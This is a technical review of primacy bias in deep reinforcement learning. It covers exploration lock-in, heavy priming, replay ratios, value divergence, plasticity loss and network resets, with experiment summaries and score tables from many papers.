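The effect is stronger for options with variable rewards, since their early rewards are more likely to fall well below their average. *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms* (2022) proves a version of this for ε-greedy agents whose exploration decreases over time. Given a safe option that always yields 0 and a risky one that yields anything from −1 to 1, the agent eventually chooses the safe one almost every time, although both average 0. If the risky option had a higher average reward, the agent would still end up choosing it under the same exploration schedule.

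Denrell and March found that slower or less precise learning weakens the bias, because the learner drops an option less quickly after a bad start. But it also persists longer with options that really are bad. Mei and colleagues' trade-off between speed and certainty is similar, although it concerns policies rather than estimates.

### What an agent learns from its own mistakes

There is strong evidence that an agent would not do better by learning from another agent's data. Ostrovski and colleagues trained passive agents on their partners' data, and the passive agents failed. In about 12 of the 57 Atari games, the passive network greatly overestimated the value of some actions, and the error grew as training went on.

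In a second version of the experiment, the "forked tandem", the two agents start out identical. The researchers trained one agent and copied it. The original then kept playing without learning, while the copy trained on the data the original produced. The copy started with a good policy and received data from that same policy, but its performance quickly collapsed in all but the easiest games. The original rarely took any action except the one it rated highest, so the data did little to constrain the copy's estimates of the others. When one of those estimates drifted too high, the copy would switch to that action, but its training data would not show the consequences.

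Giving the passive agent its partner's bootstrap targets stopped the overestimation but closed only a small part of the performance gap, so faulty targets were not the main cause. Extra updates on the same data made the passive agent worse, so too little training was not the cause either.

When 10% to 20% of the passive agent's training data came from its own play, the gap shrank substantially, and at 50% it disappeared. The feedback an agent gets from its own play, which makes lock-in possible, therefore also limits many of its errors.

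### A guarantee, and its price

Lock-in comes from the policy controlling its own data, so Chung and colleagues propose loosening that control. The agent chooses its actions from a separate behaviour policy, which gives every option a probability of at least εt at step t. Importance sampling then keeps the average update the same by dividing by the chosen action's probability under the behaviour policy.

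In the two-option example with the baseline at −1, suppose the agent now acts at random 10% of the time. Even when its policy is almost certain to pick the worse option, it tries the better one about once in 20 steps. Each choice of the worse option lowers θ by about 0.53, and each choice of the better one raises it by 20. Over 20 typical steps, the 19 worse choices lower θ by a total of about 10, and the one better choice raises it by 20. The average gain is still 0.5 per step, but the large increases now happen regularly.

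Chung and colleagues prove that the learned policy converges in probability to the best option, with any bounded baseline, if

t · εt² → ∞.

The condition comes from comparing the agent's progress towards the best option with the noise in its updates. Progress grows in proportion to t. A single update can be as large as a constant divided by εₜ, so the accumulated noise is at most of order √t/εₜ. Progress outgrows the noise if √t · εₜ grows without limit. This holds when ε is constant or shrinks like t^(−1/4), but not when it shrinks like 1/t. The proof assumes a single repeated decision, bounded rewards and a unique best option.

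The most obvious drawback of continued exploration is lost reward. In the example, acting at random 10% of the time loses 0.05 per step for as long as it continues. *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014) notes that with a constant ε, the best available bound on the total loss grows in proportion to time. Reducing ε over time reduces the loss, but the condition above limits how fast ε can fall. Even with a decay rate of 1/√t, which is slightly too fast for the guarantee, the agent would spend about 2,000 of its first million steps on each bad option.

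Importance sampling also makes the updates noisier while the policy is close to uniform, and reduces the noise only when the policy is nearly deterministic and lock-in is a risk. An entropy bonus is a simpler way to keep the policy from becoming nearly deterministic, but it also stops the agent from always choosing the best option.

A larger difficulty is that a sequence of actions can still be extremely unlikely when every action has a minimum probability. In a maze with four directions and ε at 0.1, each direction the agent does not favour has a probability of 0.025. If reaching the line takes ten such steps in a row, the agent will get there about once in ten quadrillion attempts. Mei and colleagues consider the requirement impractical for large sets of situations and actions, and impossible for infinite ones.

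## What is the primacy bias, and how was it shown?

Nikishin and colleagues coined the term "primacy bias" for overfitting to early experience in a way that harms later learning. It is one way an agent can fail to improve even after it reaches the line in the maze, where it first gets a reward to learn from, and stores that experience in its replay buffer.

A network overfits when it fits particular examples so closely that it does worse on others. To show a primacy bias, researchers must show that an agent learns badly late in training because of what it did with its early experience. The definition doesn't specify what goes wrong inside the network, and Nikishin and colleagues expected the bias to have several causes. According to the survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), later research has moved from the general idea of early overfitting towards causes that can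 be measured.

### First impressions

The name comes from psychology. Asch (1946), in *Forming impressions of personality*, told 34 people that someone was intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn and envious. Another 24 people heard the same words in reverse order. Most of the first group pictured an able person with some shortcomings, while most of the second pictured someone whose difficulties held back their abilities. Asch concluded that the first words set a direction and people interpreted the later words to fit it. The effect may be modest. FORRT's catalogue entry on replications of Asch's work, also titled *Forming impressions of personality*, lists one that found only a small primacy effect.

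Shteingart, Neiman and Loewenstein (2013), in *The Role of First Impression in Operant Learning*, analysed data from a task closer to reinforcement learning, in which 200 students chose repeatedly between two unmarked buttons. One button always paid the same amount. The other, riskier button paid either more or less, with about the same average. Students whose first try of the risky button paid well chose it 47% of the time afterwards, compared with 31% for those whose first try paid badly. The difference was still detectable on the hundredth choice.

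The hot stove effect could explain some of this, since people who start with a bad outcome have less reason to try the button again. To test this, Shteingart and colleagues fitted a standard Q-learning model to each student's choices. The model also tends to avoid options with low estimated values, but in simulations it chose the risky button 40% of the time regardless of the first outcome. A second model, in which the first outcome completely replaced the starting estimate, chose it 32% or 47% of the time depending on the first outcome, almost the same as the students. So the students probably gave the first outcome extra weight, beyond any effect it had on what they sampled later.

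### Earlier results with neural networks

Researchers had already found lasting effects of early training in networks that learn from fixed datasets. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) trained an image classifier on blurred pictures and then switched to sharp ones. If the switch came after the first 40 to 60 passes through the data, the network ended up with as much as three times the usual error rate, even after 160 further passes with sharp pictures. Starting with pure noise did less damage. Achille and colleagues argue that blurred pictures are worse because they teach the network, falsely, that images have no fine detail.

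Early training can harm a network even when the early data isn't misleading. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained a network on a random half of an image dataset and then on all of it. It reached 51.7% accuracy on new images, compared with 56.2% for a network trained on the full dataset from the start. With a different optimiser, the figures were 74.4% and 78.0%. Both networks fitted their training images equally well, so the problem appeared only on new images. *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proposes that networks keep features they learned early if those features are still useful, even when better ones are available.

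Nikishin and colleagues expected early overfitting to do more harm in reinforcement learning than in these image experiments, because an agent, unlike the image network, influences the data it sees later.

### Why early transitions get more training

A replay buffer also gives early experience more weight. Suppose the buffer keeps everything and the agent draws from it uniformly. When the buffer holds s transitions, each one has a 1/s chance of being picked in any draw. If the agent makes β draws per step in the environment, then over a run of N steps it draws transition number t about

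β (1/t + 1/(t + 1) + … + 1/N) ≈ β ln(N/t)

times. Kang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Forget-and-Grow Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning Scaling in Continuous Control*, prove bounds of this form. Here β is the replay ratio multiplied by the batch size, which is the number of transitions in each update.

In a run of a million steps with one update per step and a batch size of 256, the agent draws the 100th transition about 2,360 times and the 500,000th about 177 times. At nine updates per step, both numbers are nine times larger, so the ratio between them is still about 13. A higher replay ratio therefore doesn't change the relative weight of early experience over the whole run, but it increases how much the network trains while it has seen very little. After the first 1,000 steps, the agent has made 9,000 updates instead of 1,000, all on those first 1,000 transitions.

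Unequal sampling alone doesn't show that any harm follows. For that, someone has to change the early training and see what happens later.

### Heavy priming

Nikishin and colleagues compared two agents trained with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a widely used off-policy method that trains one network to choose actions and others to estimate their value. The task was quadruped-run, which rewards a simulated four-legged robot for running. The ordinary agent made one update per step. The other agent had the same settings, but after collecting its first 100 transitions, it paused to make 100,000 updates on those alone, then resumed normal training. The researchers called this heavy priming and ran each version ten times.

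The ordinary agents learned to run, but the primed agents did not recover, even after collecting and training on almost a million new transitions. By then, the first 100 transitions made up about 0.01% of the buffer, so the primed agents were hardly training on them any more. The damage must have persisted through the network's weights, or through the behaviour those weights produced.

The two versions differed only in the priming, so the result is good evidence that early training can ruin later learning. A penalty on large weights, a standard remedy for overfitting, did not help at any of the 11 strengths the researchers tried.

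The treatment was also extreme. With a batch size of 256, the agent would draw each of the first 100 transitions about 256,000 times during priming, roughly a hundred times as often as in an entire ordinary run of a million steps. Nikishin and colleagues say that nobody would train an agent this way in practice. The damage also may not always be permanent. In *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment on a simpler task and found that recovery was slow but possible.

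The priming experiment also doesn't show why the agent failed to recover. The primed robot may have moved so badly that its million new transitions contained little useful information, or the network may have been unable to learn from useful transitions.

### Giving the data to a fresh network

To separate these possibilities, Nikishin and colleagues ran the buffer test described in the first section, in which a newly initialized agent learned quickly from a failing agent's data. Both agents used SAC on quadruped-run. The failing agent had no special priming but made nine updates per step. The result is an average over ten runs, so lucky initial weights are unlikely to explain it.

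A robot that runs badly can still collect data good enough to teach another to run well. Each transition records what one movement did in one situation. An off-policy agent can use value estimates to link useful movements from many different attempts, so it does not have to copy whole episodes.

The new agent also made nine updates per step, so a replay ratio of nine was not harmful in itself. Both agents started with fresh weights. The difference was that the first agent's buffer was almost empty at the start, while the new agent's was large and varied. This fits the idea that the problem comes from training heavily on a small amount of early data.

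The new agent also collected its own data, but this is only a minor gap in the comparison because the agent was doing well before it had collected much. A bigger gap is that, in the paper, the buffer came from the agent with nine updates per step rather than the heavily primed agent. In a blog post, Nikishin and colleagues instead describe the source as a heavily primed agent. The paper therefore shows that priming can cause lasting failure and that a less extreme agent failed despite having adequate data, but it does not show that the heavily primed agent's data were adequate.

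### Rewards in the buffer

A second case comes from a task with very sparse rewards, in which an agent must swing a pole upright on a moving cart and earns nothing until it succeeds. DrQ, an agent that learns from images, made no progress in one run. The researchers found that about 2% of the trajectories in its buffer had reached the goal, so the run did not fail simply because the agent never found the reward.

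If the trajectories are equally long, a batch of 256 transitions would contain about five from successful attempts, so the network was regularly training on evidence of success. Nikishin and colleagues suggest that its value estimates had collapsed. When nearly every reward is zero, the training targets consist almost entirely of the network's own predictions, so if it predicts the same low value everywhere, its predictions will mostly match its targets. They concluded that the problem was optimisation rather than exploration. The same method learned the task almost perfectly when they periodically reset part of the network, which supports their view.

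This case is weaker evidence that early experience caused the collapse. The researchers did not vary the agent's early training here, and DrQ's buffer keeps only the latest 100,000 transitions, so the earliest ones drop out during a long run. After that, early experience could affect the agent only through its network's weights. The collapse may also have had little to do with early experience in particular.

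### Is there a vicious circle?

Nikishin and colleagues describe a plausible vicious circle of bad behaviour and bad data, which would connect the primacy bias to exploration lock-in. But their experiments do not measure how much the worse data add to the harm.

In the buffer experiment on the running task, a fresh network trained on the failing agent's data approached the best possible score, even though that agent had behaved poorly. This suggests that bad data were not the main obstacle. Better data might have helped the agent somewhat, but its own data already contained far more useful information than it could use.

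To measure the effect of bad data, one could prime two identical agents, then train one on only its own experience and the other on both its own experience and a healthy agent's. If the second recovered much faster, poor data would be part of the problem. The second agent would still need some of its own experience, because without feedback on its own errors it might fail as Ostrovski and colleagues' passive agents did.

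### More updates and longer targets

Heavy priming amounts to 1,000 updates for each transition collected, far beyond normal practice. Nikishin and colleagues also tested more ordinary replay ratios on ten simulated control tasks, with ten runs per task. They varied the length of the training targets as well. The one-step target described earlier uses one real reward and then the network's own estimate. An n-step target uses n real rewards before it turns to the estimate:

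r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿQ(sₙ, aₙ),

where sₙ is the situation n steps later and aₙ is the action the policy would choose there. Longer targets depend less on the network's estimates but vary more by chance. The researchers expected this extra noise to make overfitting worse.

The table shows SAC's scores without resets. Each score is the average of the middle half of the results, and the maximum possible score is 1,000.

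| Updates per step | 1-step targets | 3-step targets | 5-step targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 452 | 399 |
| 9 | 459 | 413 | 392 |
| 32 | 301 | 342 | 291 |
| 128 | 149 | not tested | not tested |
| 256 | 39 | not tested | not tested |

With one-step targets, raising the replay ratio from one update per step to 256 cuts the average score across ten tasks from 500 to 39. The drop between one and nine updates is well within the margin of error, about 100 points either way. But nine updates per step were enough to spoil learning in quadruped-run, so the average can hide a serious failure in one task.

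Scores decline with longer targets at one and nine updates per step but show no steady trend at 32, and all of these differences are small relative to the uncertainty. Better evidence comes from an Atari agent called SPR, which gained nothing from resets with 3-step targets but up to 40% with 20-step targets. If resets work by undoing early overfitting, then longer targets do seem to make it worse. But long targets could also hurt an off-policy agent because the extra rewards come from actions that an older policy chose, and the current policy might have chosen differently.

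Lower scores at high replay ratios are similarly ambiguous. An agent with 32 updates per step makes more updates throughout training, not just at the start, so the decline shows that something goes wrong with many updates per step, but not that the early ones are responsible. The priming experiment shows that early updates can cause such a decline, though only in an extreme case.

The harm also depends on the task. In cheetah-run, which uses a simulated two-legged cheetah, SAC succeeded consistently even at 32 updates per step, and resets brought no major benefit. At the same replay ratio, SAC did noticeably worse without resets in humanoid-run and in hopper-hop, which uses a one-legged robot. At low replay ratios, Nikishin and colleagues found little or no benefit from resets, and they suggest that these agents may be learning too little from their early data.

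### Later uses of the term

Researchers have since applied the idea to language models, sometimes with a different meaning. In *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment similar to the original. They trained a small language model on pairs of better and worse answers to maths problems. They first updated one version 200 times on a single small batch, then trained it on the rest of the data as usual. Its maths performance did not recover. Liu and colleagues suggest that such a model would then generate worse training data for itself, but this experiment did not test that either.

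*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) treats all of pretraining, the stage before reinforcement learning, as the early experience. To illustrate the idea, the researchers pretrained a network to classify handwritten digits, using data in which some digits were much more common than others. They then trained it with GRPO, rewarding each correct answer, and measured how many test images it could classify correctly at least once in several attempts. This number fell when GRPO started from the pretrained network, but not when it started from random weights. The more uneven the pretraining data, the longer the network took to learn the rare digits.

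This version of the primacy bias includes both failure to explore and failure to learn, which Nikishin and colleagues had tried to separate. It also covers a case that looks more like the opposite of their effect, in which later training damaged what the network had learned early. When GRPO concentrated on the rare digits, the number of solvable images rose at first and then fell, because the network was forgetting the common digits.

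Sensitivity to early data may also depend on model size. *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026) compares models that trained on the target data first with models that trained on a different kind of data first. Small models that started with the different data ended up much worse on the target, while the order made almost no difference for the largest models. The small models were large enough to learn the target data well, so a simple lack of capacity does not explain the gap. These models did not choose their own training data, so we cannot infer whether a larger agent would avoid the problem when its early mistakes also affect the data it collects.

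## What causes the primacy bias?

The heavy priming experiment showed that early training can ruin later learning, but not how. Nikishin and colleagues suspected overfitting. If they were right, a primed network should estimate values accurately for its early transitions and badly for others. Researchers have since proposed two other explanations. One is value divergence, in which the network's estimates of future reward grow uncontrollably. This would make the estimates wrong even for transitions the network has trained on. The other is loss of plasticity, in which a trained network learns less well from new data than a fresh network would. Such a network might have sensible value estimates but be slow to improve them.

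### Runaway value estimates

Hussing and colleagues ran their version of the priming experiment on finger-spin, a task in which a simulated finger spins an object. Their agent collected 1,000 random transitions, made 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 updates on them, and then trained normally. The researchers tracked the values that the critic network predicted for the actions in those transitions.

The estimates started at a reasonable level and then grew enormously. An overfitted critic would have estimated the values of these transitions accurately, because it had trained only on them.

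Hussing and colleagues think the growth starts with actions the agent has never tried. The target for each transition includes the critic's estimate for the policy's next action, which may not appear in the data. If the critic overrates that action, the policy moves towards it, because the policy learns to choose whatever the critic rates highly, and the inflated estimate enters the target. The gap between the target and the current estimate produces a large gradient, which pushes up the estimates for the recorded transitions. The critic uses the same weights for all actions, so its estimate for the untried action tends to rise too, and this raises the next target. Normally the agent would soon try the action and discover its actual value, but it collects no data during priming.

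To test the first step, the researchers penalised the policy during priming for straying from the recorded actions. The estimates still grew, but much less.

They also tested the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Their agents used Adam, which averages recent gradients (momentum) and divides each step by a running measure of gradient size. Plain gradient descent with momentum almost eliminated the divergence, while RMSProp, which keeps the division but drops the momentum, made it worse. This suggests that the division, rather than the momentum, causes the divergence.

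Adam may have diverged because it divides its steps by a running estimate of gradient size, which adjusts slowly and is too small just after gradients grow. With the settings in these experiments, a sudden and lasting jump in the gradient can make Adam's steps up to about 6.6 times their normal size. If Adam didn't also average the gradients themselves, the first step after the jump would be about 32 times normal size. Plain gradient descent may also have avoided divergence partly because it learns more slowly.

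Agents recovered more slowly after more priming. In some runs, the estimates suddenly fell from very high to very low, and the network's internal features became much less varied. Some of these agents recovered when new data arrived, but others did not, which might explain the permanent failures that Nikishin and colleagues saw. Hussing and colleagues suspect that in the worst cases the policy had collapsed and was collecting hardly any new data.

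### Divergence outside the priming experiment

Values also diverged in ordinary training. In five SAC runs on humanoid-run with 32 updates per step, they diverged at arbitrary times, including late in training. The critic's error on its own training targets also became very large, so it was failing to fit even the data it had. Hussing and colleagues conjecture that divergence depends on how well the data cover the possible situations and actions, rather than on how much experience the agent has. That would fit the earlier buffer test, in which a fresh network learned well at nine updates per step from a large and varied buffer.

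Their remedy changes one line of the critic. Let φ be the critic's features, meaning the outputs of its last hidden layer, and let w be the weights that turn them into a value. The usual estimate is Q = w · φ. The normalised version is

Q = w · φ / ‖φ‖,

where ‖φ‖ is the length of the feature vector. The estimate can then never exceed the length of w, so the earlier layers cannot inflate it by producing larger features. With this change, agents began learning immediately after 100,000 priming updates. Their estimates were also on the right scale. Rewards in these tasks are at most 1 and the discount is 0.99, so no true value can exceed about 100. Two standard remedies for overfitting, weight decay and dropout, reduced the divergence but did not prevent it.

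Feature normalization also helped in ordinary training on 15 control tasks. With eight updates per step, normalized agents matched the average performance of agents with an unnormalized critic, periodic resets and 32 updates per step. But the normalized agents did slightly worse at 32 updates per step than at eight. Resetting the actor, the network that chooses actions, recovered much of that loss, and resetting the critic as well helped further. So value divergence was a major problem but not the only one.

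These results show that heavy priming does not always destroy an agent's ability to learn, and they make overfitting an unlikely explanation for the failures on finger-spin. They do not contradict the finding that early updates can do lasting damage, and they do not establish what went wrong in the original experiment, which used a harder task and a tenth as many transitions.

### What remains of the overfitting explanation

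More updates per step can hurt performance even with normalised features. *Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Regulating Overfitting* (Li, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) reports this in fish-swim, a simulated swimming task. To check whether the agents were doing worse because they collected poor data, Li, Kumar and colleagues recorded the experience of a successful agent and released it gradually to new agents, which trained on it without acting. Agents that made more updates per step still did worse.

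They then shuffled the recording so that the first transitions no longer came mainly from a beginner's policy, but the pattern remained. So neither poor data collection nor a changing mix of data was enough to explain the failure. Shuffling did not remove every effect of early training, though, because the agents still began by training heavily on a small set of transitions.

Error on transitions held out from training was the best warning sign. Li and colleagues used each of several measures to choose among four replay ratios, then ranked the choices from 1 (best) to 4 by the resulting reward. On fish-swim, choosing by held-out error gave an average rank of 1.36, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the other measures. Across seven tasks the advantage was much smaller, at 1.61 against 1.70 for the runner-up. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this apparent overfitting might accompany, or even result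 from, errors about untried actions.

In *MAD-TD*, Voelcker, Hussing and colleagues (2024) measured these two kinds of error separately. They trained an agent to make a simulated dog walk and held back about 5% of its transitions from training. They measured the critic's error on the held-out transitions, then reset the simulator to the same states and measured the error on actions chosen by the current policy. The error was higher on the held-out transitions than on the training data, and highest on the current policy's actions.

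Overfitting could explain the difference between training and held-out error. The error is higher still on the current policy's actions because those actions differ from the ones in the buffer, which the researchers call misgeneralization. This occurred even though the agent had a normalised architecture and used the lower of two critics' estimates, a standard protection against overestimation. Overestimation also grew with the number of updates per step.

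Voelcker and colleagues then replaced 5% of each training batch with transitions from a learned model of the environment, using actions from the current policy. This stabilised training at eight updates per step without resets. An existing method that simply enlarges the buffer with generated data did not solve the problem. The critic seems to have lacked evidence about the actions the policy now preferred.

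High held-out error can also arise without memorisation. Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025) found in *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* that larger batches lowered the training error of small critics but raised their held-out error. Larger networks could use larger batches without this problem, even though they have more capacity to memorise.

To find the cause, Fu and colleagues trained a separate network to match the main critic's targets. Even a large separate network had high held-out error when a small critic produced the targets, but a smaller one did quite well on targets from a large critic. The quality of the targets mattered more than the capacity of the network fitting them. A small critic has to use the same features for many situations, so improving its estimate for one can make the targets for others less accurate.

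Overfitting in the ordinary sense may still contribute to the primacy bias, but held-out error alone cannot establish it.

### Signs of lost plasticity

Three signs of lost plasticity appear often in this research: dormant units, growing weights and a loss of feature rank.

A dormant unit produces almost no output compared with the rest of its layer. *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines the score of unit i as

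sᵢ = (average size of unit i's output) / (average size over all units in the layer),

and counts the unit as dormant if its score is at or below a chosen threshold. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. If a ReLU unit outputs zero for every example, no gradient passes through it and its incoming weights stop changing. In Atari agents trained with DQN, a deep version of Q-learning, the share of dormant units rose steadily during training.

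Learning can slow as weights grow because a step of the same length changes them proportionally less. In a network with normalization layers, multiplying the weights by a constant may leave the output unchanged. The effective learning rate is then η/‖θ‖ for Adam and η/‖θ‖² for plain gradient descent, where η is the nominal learning rate and ‖θ‖ is the length of the weight vector.

Feature rank measures how many independent directions the features use. Researchers usually count how many singular values (the strengths of those directions) are needed to reach most of their sum, such as 99%. When the rank is low, the network represents many situations almost identically and cannot easily assign them different values.

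Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, examined how well these signs predict failure in 612 training runs, mostly of SAC with unusually wide critics and no normalization. They stopped a run if the critic's error or its value estimates exceeded a very high limit. On HalfCheetah, a running task, more than three quarters of the critic's units were dormant at 16 updates per step, but the agents kept improving through 60,000 steps and none reached the limit.

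On two other tasks, Walker2d and Ant, runs with identical settings had different outcomes depending on the seed. At four updates per step, 31 of 64 Walker2d runs and 11 of 32 Ant runs reached the limit within 80,000 steps. The table shows how well measurements at step 15,000 predicted which runs would reach it. A score of 1 means perfect prediction and 0.5 means chance.

| Measurement at step 15,000 | Walker2d | Ant |
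|---|---|---|
| Early growth of value estimates | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| Fall in feature rank since learning began | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Share of dormant units | 0.38 | 0.37 |

Dormant units were not a useful warning sign. On Walker2d, falling rank was about as good a warning sign as value growth, and the two tended to begin at about the same time, so rank loss may be part of divergence rather than a rival explanation. The title's claim that rank collapse is recoverable also calls for some caution, because one HalfCheetah run that continued to 200,000 steps ended at less than half its best performance, with growing value estimates, although it never reached the limit.

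Preventing divergence did not guarantee good learning either. On Walker2d, layer normalization, which rescales the outputs of each hidden layer, reduced the number of diverging runs from 17 of 32 to none. But on seeds where neither version diverged, agents with layer normalization finished with about a third of the reward of agents without it. Bu and colleagues chose wide networks to make divergence common. With standard networks and smaller batches, none of 24 Walker2d runs reached the limit within 40,000 steps, even at 16 updates per step.

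A unit's output does not always show whether the unit can learn, which is one reason dormancy can mislead. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning*, show that normalization, branching connections and alternatives to ReLU can all make output an unreliable sign of a unit's ability to learn. They propose measuring the gradient each unit receives instead. In a modern network learning the dog-walk task, the usual dormancy score missed units with very small gradients and flagged others that were still learning.

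### When features stop changing

Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, offer an explanation that does not depend on dormant units. They propose that after early training, a network can keep adjusting its outputs while barely changing its features. It then behaves approximately like a linear model:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀),

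where θ₀ holds the weights after early training and θ the current weights. The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) acts as a fixed set of features, and further training only changes how the network combines them. Researchers call this the lazy regime. Suppose early training taught the maze agent to represent its position well but shapes poorly. In the lazy regime, it could change how much it relied on position, but it would struggle to develop a good shape detector.

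The idea comes partly from grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later starts to succeed on new ones. Lyle and colleagues trained a small network to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 117, using a fifth of all possible pairs as training examples. Such networks typically fitted those pairs within 1,000 steps but could keep failing on the rest for a very long time.

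The researchers then tried re-warming, which means raising the effective learning rate again during training. They rescaled each layer's weights to their original size so that weight growth could not cancel the increase. Raising the learning rate to 0.01 changed the features and led the network to solve new pairs, even after several hundred thousand steps at a low rate, but raising it to 0.001 did neither.

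Re-warming, combined with weight rescaling, also closed the accuracy gap on the image problem that Ash and Adams had studied. A network that started on part of the dataset ended up as accurate as one that had all of it from the start. When the weights could grow freely, the same kind of schedule changed the features less and gave worse results. These networks learned from fixed labels, so neither exploration nor runaway value estimates could have caused the gap.

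In reinforcement learning, the benefits were less reliable. Lyle and colleagues trained DQN on Atari games at a high replay ratio, cycling the learning rate between 0.000001 and 0.0000625. This beat both constant rates in several games, but learning was sometimes unstable, for example in Seaquest. Stopping after ten cycles and continuing at a constant low rate produced large and consistent improvements, including in Seaquest. At a low replay ratio, the effects varied by game, and a single decay of the learning rate often did about as well as repeated cycles.

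These Atari scores fit the lazy-regime account, but they are less direct evidence for it than the image experiments, which also measured how the features changed. A higher learning rate affects many other things in a reinforcement learning agent, including how quickly its targets and data change.

Nguyen and colleagues found evidence of the lazy regime in language models trained with RLVR. They compared the output probabilities of four such models with those of linear approximations built around the models' starting weights. The KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match, was between 0.04 and 0.13. For two models trained on example answers instead, it was about 13 and 18. Small changes do not prove that a model cannot change, because its existing features may already suffice for the task. The approximation also started to become less accurate when they trained a model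 on hard problems for much longer.

### Action noise and plasticity

An agent's exploration can affect how easily its network learns. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) studied PPO, an on-policy method. For movements such as turning a joint, a PPO agent usually draws each action from a bell curve. The network sets the curve's centre μ, and a separate parameter sets its width σ. When the curve is narrow, the agent explores little.

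For a single action a, the log-probability that PPO adjusts is

log π(a) = −(a − μ)² / (2σ²) − log σ + constant.

For a Gaussian policy with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the log-probability of an action a has slope (a − μ)/σ² with respect to μ. Actions typically fall about σ away from μ, so the typical slope has magnitude 1/σ, and the curvature has magnitude 1/σ². If σ falls from 1 to 0.1, gradients become about ten times larger and the curvature a hundred times larger. Gradient descent becomes unstable when the learning rate exceeds 2 divided by the curvature, so a learning rate that was safe early in training may later be far too high. Grieco and colleagues prove related bounds for PPO's full objective, and their measurements on a simulated robot arm roughly matched these powers of σ.

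They tested the effect on Slippery Ant, a walking task in which the friction of the ground changes every two million steps. Ordinary PPO eventually collapses on this task, and σ shrinks as it does. Lowering the learning rate in proportion to σ² prevented the collapse, but the reward stalled at just over 2,000, compared with about 4,000 for successful methods. In another experiment, they made σ in ordinary PPO follow the values recorded from an agent with weight decay and a modified Adam optimizer, and it then performed about as well as that agent. Much of the benefit of those remedies therefore seems to come from keeping the action distribution wide, at least on this benchmark.

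The researchers also trained a simulated robot arm to reach targets and then locked one of its joints. When they reset σ to 1, without resetting the network, the arm adapted within 100 training iterations. Agents without this reset did much worse, even with a small entropy bonus. The reset also performed better on a real arm, although they tested only one trained policy per method there.

Changing σ alone restored adaptation, so the network could still learn the new task, although its poor performance could have been mistaken for a sign of damaged weights. But a wider distribution both makes gradients smaller and provides more varied experience, so the robot test doesn't show how much of the problem was exploration lock-in.

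### One symptom with several causes

A remedy can work without showing what caused the problem. *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic* (Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) compared 64 agent designs on 14 tasks. Full resets, which researchers usually regard as a cure for lost plasticity, also changed the measures of overestimation and overfitting, often by more than the methods designed to address them. Layer normalization reduced overestimation more than methods built for that purpose. How these measures related to performance varied greatly from task to task.

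Value divergence is the best-supported explanation for the primacy bias in off-policy agents that make many updates per step without normalization. Once normalization controls the size of the value estimates, errors about untried actions and poor targets become more plausible explanations, as in the dog-walk and fish-swim experiments. The apparent collapse of the cart-pole agent's value estimates looks more like a loss of useful features, though nobody has established the cause.

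Unchanging features best explain the primacy bias in image networks that were first trained on only part of their data. Narrow action distributions matter most for PPO agents whose task changes, although later training can cause these agents to fail as much as early experience can.

"Primacy bias" therefore refers to a symptom, lasting harm from early training, that can have different causes. Not every failure at a high replay ratio is an example of it. When a humanoid's value estimates diverge late in training, early experience may have played no part.

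## What do network resets repair, and what do they leave in place?

A fresh network learned well from a failing agent's buffer, which suggests replacing the network during training and keeping the data. Nikishin and colleagues proposed doing this on a schedule. A reset discards whatever the old weights had learned, good or bad, so it can help even when the cause of the failure is unknown, but it adds no new experience to the buffer.

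### The procedure

At preset steps during training, a reset gives some or all of the network's layers new random weights and clears the optimizer's running averages for those weights. It leaves the replay buffer unchanged. The agent then resumes acting and learning with no extra training first, so it performs badly for a while after each reset.

How much to reset, and how often, depends on the agent. Nikishin and colleagues used three:

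| Agent | Input | Layers reset | Interval | Buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPR | Atari images | last of 5 | 20,000 steps | all experience |
| SAC | robot's physical state | all | 200,000 steps | all experience |
| DrQ | images of a robot | last 3 of 7 | 200,000 steps | latest 100,000 transitions |

In results published in 2022, resets raised the scores of three algorithms on two benchmarks. On Atari 100k, which has 26 games and allows 100,000 steps of experience in each, SPR rose from 0.380 to 0.478 on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human scores 1. On the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated robot tasks with a maximum score of 1,000, SAC rose from 501 to 656 and DrQ from 569 to 762. These figures are interquartile means, which average the middle half of the results, and they compare the best settings found with and without resets.

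With resets, SPR improved in 18 of the 26 games. Its ordinary mean score rose from 0.578 to 0.911, but about half of the increase came from one game, Up N Down. In Pong, the agent went from slightly ahead of its opponent to well behind.

The benefit also depends heavily on the replay ratio. This table sets SAC's earlier scores with one-step targets beside its scores with resets:

| Updates per step | Without resets | With resets |
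|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 401 |
| 9 | 459 | 628 |
| 32 | 301 | 651 |
| 128 | 149 | 584 |
| 256 | 39 | 520 |

Resets more than double the score at 32 updates per step. At one update per step they seem to lower it, although the margins of error overlap. A likely reason is that the new network needs many updates to relearn. With resets 200,000 steps apart, an agent gets 200,000 updates between resets at one update per step and 6.4 million at 32.

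### Which parts of the procedure matter

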